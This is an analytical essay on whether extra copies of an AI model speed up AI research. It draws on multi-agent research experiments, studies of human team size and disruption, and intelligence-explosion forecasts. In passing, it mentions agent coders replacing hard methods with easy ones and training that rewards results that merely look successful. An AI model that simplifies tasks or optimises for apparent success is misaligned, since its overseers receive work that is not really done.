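*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) compared systems with different structures on the main questions of three recent machine learning conference papers. The systems had no web access and were not shown the papers' findings. Du and Chung had split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and an AI grader counted how many of these each system's report contained. Its grades agreed closely with those of a human expert who did not know which system had written each report.

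Their own system, Station, had earlier found the setting that the NanoGPT speedrun's code was ignoring. Its six agents, which run on three different models, choose their own directions and read one another's papers. They recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4 percent. AI Scientist-v2, which explores a branching tree of experiments under a central controller, recovered between 14.4 and 20.6 percent, depending on the model. Branches of the tree can run in parallel, but each experiment has to wait for the one it builds on.

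The centralized systems often stalled early. When investigating whether an AI trained to play a box-pushing puzzle plans ahead, they began by choosing unsuitable things to measure inside that AI, which hindered all their later work. In studying patterns in a language model's outputs, they kept describing one kind of pattern and barely explored what it could be used for.

Station's agents also did worse where one finding had to build on another. They could usually detect the puzzle player's plans but had trouble changing those plans to see whether its moves changed too. Two rules help with this. Each agent has to commit to a research proposal for a fixed period, which a supervisor agent checks, and all agents regularly have to reconsider whether their work matters. Without these rules, recovery on the puzzle question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, and the agents did much worse on the findings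 about changing the plans. Some of the work seems to need one agent that stays with a problem, even in a team of peers.

The agents were worse at choosing questions than at doing experiments. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

Station's lead calls for caution. Du and Chung built it, and Chung also coauthored the puzzle paper, the source of the question on which Station did best. The systems had equal time for experiments, but only Station mixed models. The results favor peers over these two coordinated systems, but they don't show that six agents do better than one, because the comparison included no single agent with the same resources.

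### Coordination failures and weak models

A team of agents can fail because the agents work badly together or because the model would have failed alone. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, and Kim and colleagues use these types divided into three groups. In specification failures, the roles or instructions are wrong from the start. In failures between agents, the agents misunderstand or ignore one another. In verification failures, no agent catches a bad result.

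The groups don't fully answer the question, because an agent working alone can also misread its instructions or accept a bad result. A more direct test is whether a single agent with the same model and total budget would probably have made the same mistake.

| What went wrong | Group | Likely with one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator gave orders without knowing the tools | Specification | No |
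| Another agent carried out an order differently | Between agents | No |
| An evaluator trusted a report instead of the raw logs | Verification | Possibly |
| A coder replaced a hard method with an easy one | Weak model | Yes |
| Agents chose questions about minor details | Weak model | Yes |

By this test, most of the problems Trehan and Chopra list come from the model. Their agents defaulted to outdated software from their training data, simplified whatever was difficult, and had poor judgment about experiments. Rearranging the agents would probably not have helped much.

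Misunderstandings between agents were also fairly rare in the counts by Kim and colleagues. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in coordinated teams, 3.2 percent among peers and 12.4 percent in mixed teams. Forgetting something already established was more common, at 16 to 25 percent for agents working alone, and a coordinator reduced it to 8.3 percent. But such counts understate how much coordination hinders a team, because a team can run out of budget without making any identifiable mistake, as happened in many of the failures that Yang and Shi recorded.

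### What better models and tools might change

Many of these stalls may be temporary. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models should forget less and abandon hard methods less often. However, better models also improve the single agent that a team has to beat, and they don't make up for a poor structure. Station's two competitors ran on 2026 models and still missed about four fifths or more of the findings.

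Better ways of sharing work could make more difference. *WybeCoder* (2026) presents a system for writing programs whose correctness a computer can prove, and compares giving more computing to one attempt with starting a second, separate attempt. For agents that work through a program in sequence, a second attempt becomes the better choice after about 22 calls to the model. For a team that splits the proof into parts and shares its progress, this happens after about 1,200 calls. So when a computer can check the work, a team that shares results can use far more computing effectively before best-of-n becomes the better choice.

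Large teams may also do better if their agents read less. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor results of earlier large teams to agents reading without limit. Its agents post findings in a shared store and cite the ones they use, so important messages are easy to find. Nobody assigns jobs, so an agent that fails doesn't hold up the others. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. In tests on finding information in web documents, the share of correct answers that relied on a document only a teammate had opened rose from 9 percent with two agents to 24 percent with eight. However, searching for documents is unusually easy to divide, and the same design might do little for a long diagnosis.

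Early signs suggest that teams of agents can find something new. Du and Chung asked Station's agents how a trait, such as a liking for cats, passes from one language model to another through training on unrelated numbers. The agents found that the transfer failed when the additions they trained in the second model were too large, and that training only that model's early layers restored it. Another group had already reported the failure, though after the agents' training data ended. The fix seems to be new, but it comes from a single run that the developers searched for interesting findings.

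Some work may not need a team of specialist agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces the team with one agent that has a library of skills, and reports similar performance with less delay and far fewer tokens. This stops working when the library contains too many similar skills, because the agent picks the wrong one. As long as the agent can reliably pick the right skill, a laboratory could let one copy take a project through all its stages, and use the other copies for separate projects or to check the first copy's results.

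## What human research teams show about size and coordination

Teams of AI agents have existed for only a few years, and their developers ran many of the tests on them. People have done research in teams for far longer, and databases list the authors and citations of tens of millions of papers. Researchers can use these databases to compare single authors with teams of fifty, but not to find out how long the work took or how the authors divided it.

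### More authors, more citations

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported that teams produce more highly cited work than people working alone. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, list later studies with similar results. They also find that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

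Part of this advantage may come from the number of authors rather than the quality of the work. Larger teams know more people who might cite their paper, and their members write more later papers in which they can cite it themselves.

Citations per paper are also a poor guide to what a laboratory gains from extra researchers. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) reports that ten-person teams were 50 percent more likely than solo authors to write a paper in the most cited 5 percent. Suppose a solo paper has a 5 percent chance of ranking that high and a ten-author paper has a 7.5 percent chance. Ten people who each write a paper alone will then produce 0.5 such papers on average, nearly seven times as many as if they write one together. But if each of them needs ten times as long to write a paper alone, the team will produce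 more in the same time. Author lists don't record the hours each person worked, so they can't show which arrangement is more productive.

### Measuring disruption

Citation counts don't distinguish between a paper that replaces earlier work and one that extends it. The disruption index, introduced by Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith in 2017, tries to do this by looking at what later papers cite:

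disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for a paper that later papers always cite together with its references, to 1, for a paper that has completely replaced its references in later citations.

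Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. The index is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. Now suppose the paper had also cited a famous paper, which is cited by five of those 30 and by another 395 later papers that cite neither the original paper nor its other references. Then 25 papers cite only the original paper, 15 cite it together with its references, and 455 cite only the references, so the index falls to (25 − 15) / 495, or about 0.02. One extra reference lowers the index by about nine tenths, even though the research is the same.

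### Disruption falls as teams grow

Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and published the final version of their study in *Nature* in 2019. In the 2017 version, they reported that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Small teams also built more on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes.

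The software evidence, which seems closest to work in an AI laboratory, is the thinnest. Wu and colleagues started with about 16 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the network they used to measure disruption included only 26,900, and 69 percent of those had the maximum score. They counted one project as citing another if a main contributor to the first had copied code from the second while working on the first. The pattern for papers held in 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, which includes machine learning. Researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, but the database included only journals.

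People who like to work alone may also differ from people who join large teams. The researchers therefore compared papers that the same author wrote with different numbers of colleagues, and controlled for the content of each paper's title and abstract. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained after these adjustments.

This comparison can't fully account for how people choose projects. A physicist might work out a speculative idea alone but join forty others to run an expensive experiment. The difference in disruption would then come from the project rather than the size of the team. Working conditions may also matter. In the same study, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, perhaps because the agencies preferred safe proposals.

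### Longer reference lists

In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue that growing reference lists distort the index. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer lists raise c, which pushes the index toward zero. Teams grew over the same decades, so large teams could look less disruptive only because more of their papers are recent.

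They tested the effect of length using a journal that published some of its articles in a longer, online-only format. The long articles averaged 57 references and the others 41, but their team sizes and citation counts were similar. The long articles had index values closer to zero, and their extra references accounted for all of the average difference in those values.

Petersen and colleagues then analyzed 7.8 million papers, controlling for references and citations. The index now rose slightly with team size, but the difference between 2 and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations. They also criticize Wu and colleagues for mostly ranking papers by percentile. Because most papers have an index close to zero, a tiny change can move a paper past many others.

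Wu and two other colleagues replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They reproduced the positive result but attributed it to counting citations for only five years, because papers by small teams often take longer to attract attention. When they followed papers for ten years or more, larger teams again had lower scores. The result also reversed when they measured the same 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and after twenty, so the reversal did not come from comparing different papers.

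The most useful attempt to settle this disagreement is probably *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025). It ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same 108,322 papers, mostly in biology and medicine. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions they considered most defensible, which compared authors with themselves, controlled for citations and followed papers for at least ten years. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these and significantly more disruptive in none.

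But the effect was tiny. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30 percent of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that, in practice, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of work. They assume that the index measures disruption. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject that assumption in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

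### Missing references

A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score if anyone cites it, because b and c are both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) examined 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. They were responding to a different study, in which Park, Leahey and Funk reported that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that most of that decline came from missing data.

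Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answer in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains large when they leave out papers without references. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Both sides published in *Nature* on August 12, 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. In their new title, the critics claim only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

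Gaps in reference data could also affect comparisons of team size, since older papers have fewer authors and worse records. Missing references can't explain the whole effect, because Leibel and Bornmann used only papers with complete reference data and still found a small disadvantage for large teams.

### A new measure and a quick reply

The dispute resumed in October 2026. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were about as long as those in single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. They also propose calculating the index separately for each reference and averaging the results. This new measure rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the original index does.

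Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new measure classifies almost every important paper as disruptive. A 1995 paper that confirmed and extended the discovery of Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of matter, scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that score negative on the original index, 106 score positive on the new one.

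This happens because little-cited references can't produce negative scores. Suppose 100 papers cite the focal paper and only 20 cite a particular one of its references. Even if all 20 also cite the focal paper, the score for that reference is (80 − 20) / 100, or 0.6. Most papers have many little-cited references, so an average that counts every reference equally will be high.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Teams were more likely than single authors to produce papers in the lowest 5 percent of the original index, which are the papers that most strongly develop earlier work. This is good evidence that reference length doesn't explain everything. But it doesn't establish that large teams produce fewer highly disruptive papers, because they could produce more papers at both extremes.

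Wu is a coauthor of the 2019 study and both replies, so the independent reanalyses deserve more weight. They disagree about the direction of the effect, and the two that report its size in standard deviations find it very small. A laboratory should therefore not keep its groups of AI copies small just because large human teams supposedly produce less disruptive work. Work that develops existing methods may also be good enough for the laboratory, since shallow and moderate changes produced most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun.

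### Flat and tall teams

A team's structure may matter more than its size. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, measure hierarchy by the share of members in leading roles. A ten-person team with five leaders scores 0.5 and counts as flatter than one with a single leader, which scores 0.1. They estimated this share for 16.4 million papers that don't state who did what.

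Tall teams, those with a small share of leaders, produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited more at first but had less influence in the long run. When team size was the same, a person was more likely to produce disruptive work in a flat team than in a tall one. However, people may form flat teams when they have a new idea and tall ones when they need to carry out an established plan. The doubts about measuring disruption also apply here.

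Size and hierarchy are also hard to separate, because large teams tend to be more hierarchical, or "taller". *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of 150,817 papers with statements of each author's contribution, finds that East Asia's large teams contribute to the dominance of tall teams there.

*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) cites earlier research suggesting that flat teams suit complex, changing and creative tasks, while hierarchies can help with stable and predictable ones. The experiments with AI teams had similar results. A coordinator helped most with financial questions that divide easily, while agents working as peers did better on open-ended research. But the reasons may differ, because junior people in a hierarchy may lose motivation when they feel unfairly treated, and that is probably not why agents with a coordinator got stuck.

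### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this was a gross oversimplification, but adding people does take up time in two ways. Newcomers need training from the people who already know the project, and a larger team spends more time communicating.

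Suppose each programmer spends 5 percent of the week keeping each colleague informed. Five programmers then lose 20 percent of their time and do four person-weeks of work a week. Ten lose 45 percent and do 5.5 person-weeks, and twenty lose 95 percent and do one. Suppose also that newcomers contribute nothing for four weeks, during which training them takes half of the original team's working time.

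| Team | Time to finish 16 person-weeks of work | Time to finish 80 person-weeks of work |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Five more, who need training | 5.5 weeks | 17.1 weeks |
| Five more, who need no training | 2.9 weeks | 14.5 weeks |
| Fifteen more, who need no training | 16 weeks | 80 weeks |

When training is included, five extra people delay the short project but speed up the long one. Copies are closer to the rows without training, so a laboratory could add a few of them even near a deadline. The last row shows that communication alone can still delay a project. That row assumes that everyone has to inform everyone else, but copies can often avoid this by reporting to a coordinator or writing to a shared log.

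### Which causes apply to copies

A new copy of an AI model avoids most of the training that a new team member needs, because it can start with an existing copy's full context. Processing that context still takes computation, and notes provided in its place may leave things out.

Copies of a model also need their teammates' knowledge less than people do. As science grows, people specialize more narrowly and need colleagues who know other fields. Huang and Xie mention this as one reason large teams might do better work. A single copy already knows something about nearly every field, so putting ten together adds much less knowledge than pairing a chemist with a statistician. Some of the human advantage of teamwork is therefore unlikely to carry over to copies.

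The communication problem carries over to copies, though its size may be very different. Copies read and write much faster than people and can exchange complete logs. But they still have to understand what they read, and copies working on connected parts still have to wait for one another's decisions.

Careers and credit probably matter much less for copies of a model than for human teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams avoid risk because they need steady successes to keep their funding and have more reputation to lose. A copy has no salary to protect, but the laboratory has to pay for chips and may prefer safe projects for the same reason a funding agency does. Training could also make models cautious by rewarding them for results that look successful.

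Trammell points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, will also presumably not be tempted to leave and start rival companies. According to some economic models, this would speed up technological development a great deal. The benefit would come from replacing people with AI systems, however, so a laboratory would get it even with few copies.

Similar thinking is probably a worse problem for copies of one model than for people. Human teammates may come to agree too easily, but they usually start with different training and experience. Copies lack those differences, and giving them the same context makes them even more alike. This similarity saves training time, but it can also make their attempts more redundant. To reduce this redundancy, a laboratory might give every copy the facts about the code and the failed experiments but withhold other copies' opinions about what to try next.

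Large and small teams choose different projects mostly because of how human institutions work. Large teams often form around expensive equipment, and their papers differ from those of small teams for that reason. A laboratory using copies of an AI model can assign one copy to an expensive training run or a hundred to a cheap theoretical question, so the number of copies need not depend on the kind of project.

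### What this means for the ratings

Human teams provide the most useful evidence on merge cost. Brooks's law supports rating merge cost higher when copies work on closely connected parts, such as sections of one paper, than when they run separate experiments. It does not provide a numerical estimate for copies, because they may need much less effort to communicate than people do. The evidence on flat teams weakly supports trying peer groups for open-ended work.

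The dispute over disruption also supports giving the task of forming a research direction a low rating for ease of checking. Experts can disagree about whether a Nobel Prize-winning paper broke with earlier work or extended it, and the original index may need ten years of citations to stabilize. This matters little for checking code or measuring a model's error, which takes minutes or hours.

Studies of human teams are a poor guide to how independent copies' attempts would be, because people start out more different from one another than copies do. Direct tests of how often copies repeat an idea or make the same mistake are much better evidence. The human studies also don't show serial depth, since a paper with fifty authors could have taken three steps in sequence or three hundred. They can't be used to estimate a parallelization exponent either, because none of them compares a team's output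 with the hours its members worked.

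## Combining the scores into an estimate of what more copies buy

An estimate of how much extra copies would speed up a laboratory's research has to start from the ratings of the separate activities, because studies of human teams don't provide that figure.

| Activity | Kind of work | Serial depth | Independence of attempts | Ease of checking | Merge cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Producing candidates | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
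| Ideas | Forming a direction | High | Low | Low | High |
| Code | New prototypes | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Code | Large, well-specified builds | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Code | Performance tuning | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Running experiments | Many small runs | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Running experiments | One large run | High | Low | High | Low |
| Diagnosis | Known suspects and a cheap test | Medium | High | High | Low |
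| Diagnosis | Unknown cause | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Analysis | All | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Writing | All | High | Low | Medium | High |

Only three rows have low serial depth, and unlike the hyperparameter sweep, none of them got the best rating on every measure. Ratings also vary a lot within an activity, depending on what kind of code a project needs.

### A project of 100 days

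Serial depth limits how much extra copies can speed up the work. Under the cutoffs used for the ratings, the speedup is at most 2x for work with high serial depth and at most 10x for medium, but can exceed 10x for low. Poor ratings on the other measures reduce the speedup further, but there is no formula for how much, so the estimates are guesses.

In this invented example, one copy would take 100 days to finish a project, and the laboratory can either assign 30 copies to it or run one copy that thinks 30 times as fast.

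| Activity | Days with one copy | Speedup from 30 copies | Days with 30 copies | Days with one fast copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Code | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 25 | 2 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Experiments | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Analysis and writing | 15 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 2.1 | 48 | 22.7 |

Thirty copies finish the project 2.1 times faster, and the fast copy finishes it 4.4 times faster. Experiments take 20 days either way because the laboratory has no extra chips.

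The figure for the fast copy is probably too high. It was calculated as if diagnosis were all thinking, but much of that time is spent waiting for test runs. If half of the 25 days of diagnosis is waiting, the fast copy needs about 35 days and is only 2.9 times as fast as an ordinary copy.

The speedup from 30 copies is also most uncertain for diagnosis. If the copies don't speed up diagnosis at all, the project takes 60.5 days, 1.7 times faster than with one copy. If they divide it perfectly, the project takes 36.3 days, 2.8 times faster. A project that needs mostly prototypes might get a speedup of 2 for code instead of 10, and take 60 days. Raising the speedup for code above 10 would save at most three days.

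### When researchers change what they work on

The sum assumes that the laboratory does the same project in the same way regardless of how many copies it has. If copies are cheap, researchers will probably choose more work that can be divided among them. Suppose they switch to a project with 60 days of code, 10 of ideas, 5 of diagnosis, 15 of experiments, and 10 of analysis and writing. The speedup for each activity stays the same, but 30 copies now speed up the whole project by a factor of 3.1. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on how valuable the new project is.

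Researchers can also change how they do a project, for example by testing more of a training program before launch, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3.

The copies could also work on separate projects. If each project's experiments occupy all the laboratory's chips for 20 days, the chips can serve only five projects in 100 days, so 30 copies produce at most five times as much as one. The fast copy completes 4.4 projects in that time, which is close to this limit.

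The gain from each copy may fall when there are far more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce might divide up the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to share. A speedup measured with 30 copies would then be a poor basis for estimating the speedup from 3,000.

### Published values of the exponent

Models of a whole field usually don't distinguish between activities and count n workers as n^λ effective workers. In the invented example, a speedup of 2.1 from 30 copies corresponds to a λ of about 0.2, and five times the output corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. Both values include the effect of limited chips, which some models count separately.

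Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated λ from US productivity and research spending between 1948 and 2014. Their best fit was 1.33, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. But the standard error was about 0.8, so the data can't rule out a λ of zero. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ. The measure of research is also rough, because it is spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

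Erdil and colleagues also cite an analysis of many earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. That suggests λ is below 1, but this evidence is again about research in general rather than machine learning.

Chess software is a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, where β measures how quickly research gets harder. The ratio alone doesn't determine λ, so it doesn't show how well the work parallelizes. For each of four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one growth rate.

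The values forecasters use are therefore mostly assumptions, including the 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and the values implied by the slow corporations thought experiment.

### Slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who work on AI forecasting, devised that thought experiment to help people judge how much automated research would speed up AI progress. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fifth as many employees, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and a fiftieth as much time. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, all as good as the best human researchers and working 50 times as fast.

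Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp seems at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to have just the amount of labor beyond which more stops helping. Imaginary aliens who worked 50 times as slowly as people could likewise ask how much working at human speed would help them.

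One commenter objected that SlowCorp would fail partly because its methods were designed for other conditions. It would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish a normal large training run. If AI research had always been done under these conditions, the largest runs would be much more parallel and researchers would have automated more of their experiments. A SlowCorp with methods suited to them would do better, which makes the gap between the companies a weaker guide to what AutomatedCorp would gain, though the commenter could not say how much weaker.

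Another commenter thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand AI research groups might each find the same 20 insights. Someone replied that AutomatedCorp's workers would still be 50 times as fast, even at a λ of 0.4, which shrinks the gain from having 50 times as many workers to about fivefold. They said 0.4 was about the lowest value they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage therefore comes from speed and skill, so even a correct guess of a twentyfold speedup would be weak evidence about the value of extra copies.

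### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

A similar dispute concerns *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman. One critic called it a bet against Amdahl's law. If AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI doesn't really help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can't become more than 100 times as fast.

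The reply was that the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition at least as good as the best people at the whole job, and about 30 times as fast. Even if copies couldn't share those ten activities, a single copy would do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. The same applies to the example project, because the fast copy gains most on the activities that 30 copies can't divide.

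This reply is convincing for AI systems that meet the definition, as long as experiments don't slow them down. The critic was mainly worried about earlier systems that are still bad at something important, such as choosing experiments. Thousands of fast copies that choose experiments badly might be of little use. By the end, the two largely agreed that their disagreement was about how long it would take to go from an AI system that can do all the programming to one that can do all the research.

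The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI will automate its own development, also depends heavily on this stage. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the model's speed of progress after full automation of coding is highly sensitive to how quickly research taste improves. When they replaced one set of assumptions about taste with their own measurements, the share of simulations in which better taste alone produced ever faster progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. If it is right, a laboratory that has automated coding would gain more from better judgment than from more copies writing code.

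### Too few chips

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra labor can make up for scarce computing. They collected or guessed figures for staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used much more computing per employee. From this, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labor can replace computing fairly easily.

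They then measured computing by how many experiments it could support at nearly the size of the largest models. These experiments required more computing as models grew, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is close enough to zero that error could explain it. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

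If labor and computing count equally at the start, and copies then raise labor thirtyfold while computing stays the same, the elasticity of 2.58 implies about 12 times as much research effort, before any loss from duplicated work. The elasticity of zero implies no gain.

Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version but did not put much weight on it. They had data on only four companies, and assumed that spending on research computing was a fixed multiple of spending on training. The method also assumes companies buy the most cost-effective mix of labor and chips. One commenter doubted this, guessing that Anthropic would gain more from extra researchers than from extra chips, even though it spent more on chips.

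### Feedback loops

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would then produce still better AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress would keep accelerating through this loop, without more people or chips, if the product of three numbers is above 1: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly AI's capabilities respond to better algorithms.

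They set the response of algorithms to research effort at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes many benchmark scores, and set the response of capabilities to algorithms at 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would then have to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6, which is below the required 1, but they think the return has been rising.

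This calculation doesn't need a separate value of λ because it relies on steady past growth, so it could go wrong if the number of copies suddenly jumped. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the relationship to hold if AI pushes progress far from its usual path. That may already be starting. They quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be subjective but easy to collect, and they would separate the value of extra researchers from that of extra chips.

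Other models rely on the number of AI researchers continuing to grow. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI systems that become more capable but don't need less compute to run can't sustain exponential progress, because the same chips can't run more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes higher economic output paying for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Such results may depend heavily on whether research can make use of all the extra workers.

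### A ceiling on useful copies

Trammell argues that research can't absorb extra copies without limit. In his July 2026 model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities. One is the supply of researchers, chips and other inputs. The other is what he calls parallelization technology, the means to divide work among many researchers, coordinate them and combine their results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. When this technology is the scarcer of the two, extra copies add nothing until it improves.

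Suppose a laboratory has 100 copies and tools that can make good use of up to 100,000. If the number of copies grows tenfold a year and better tools double that limit each year, the number of copies reaches the limit after about 4.3 years. From then on, effective research doubles each year, no matter how much faster the number of copies grows.

What happens after AI research is fully automated depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

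| Growth of parallelization technology | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The usual forecasts hold, including an explosion if the returns to research are high enough |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

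Trammell thinks a shortage of inputs has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why nobody has had to measure the ceiling. Switching from people to AI researchers, who may be much easier to coordinate, could also raise the ceiling a great deal at once. But improving coordination further takes research, some of which may have to be done in sequence. Better coordination also wouldn't shorten a training run, so serial depth could remain a limit even for copies that shared everything they knew.

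The model's sharp cutoff is probably too simple. In the example project, the benefit of extra copies would fade gradually, because different activities stop benefiting at different numbers of copies. For very large numbers of copies, the model is still more realistic than a constant exponent, which implies that enough copies could finish any project in ten minutes.

### Has anyone run the test?

Trammell proposes testing increasingly large groups of agents on the same task, and suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as one such task. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that size.

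Nobody seems to have published the full test on an AI research problem, but several experiments cover parts of it. The largest is *Agensh* (2026), in which up to 1,024 agents spent six hours recreating pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

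*Agensh* also reports that eight agents first exceeded 30 percent of the tests passed at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. If those were the exact times, 16 times as many agents worked three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. The checks seem to have been half an hour apart, so the true value could be as low as 0.25 or much higher than 0.4. The task was also to recreate an existing program, which is easier to divide than most research.

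*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closer to AI research. It tested one, two, four and eight agents on machine learning tasks for 72 hours, and a smooth curve with diminishing returns fits the scores well. But each additional agent seems to have come with another chip, so the gains can't be credited to the agents alone. Eight agents are also too few to show where a large group would stop improving.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four parallel agents did no better than one on a task much like the speedrun. On a different task, the four scored 21 percent higher than one agent, but their progress slowed there too. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent the slowdown, but having them periodically discard their history helped. Some plateaus may come from how agents handle long sessions rather than a limit on how far the problem can be divided among copies.

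Other results suggest that better coordination raises the limit. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100, but agents in teams kept improving for longer. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than one big team or 100 separate agents. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with specialized roles and shared experience wrote chip programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those written by agents exploring independently.

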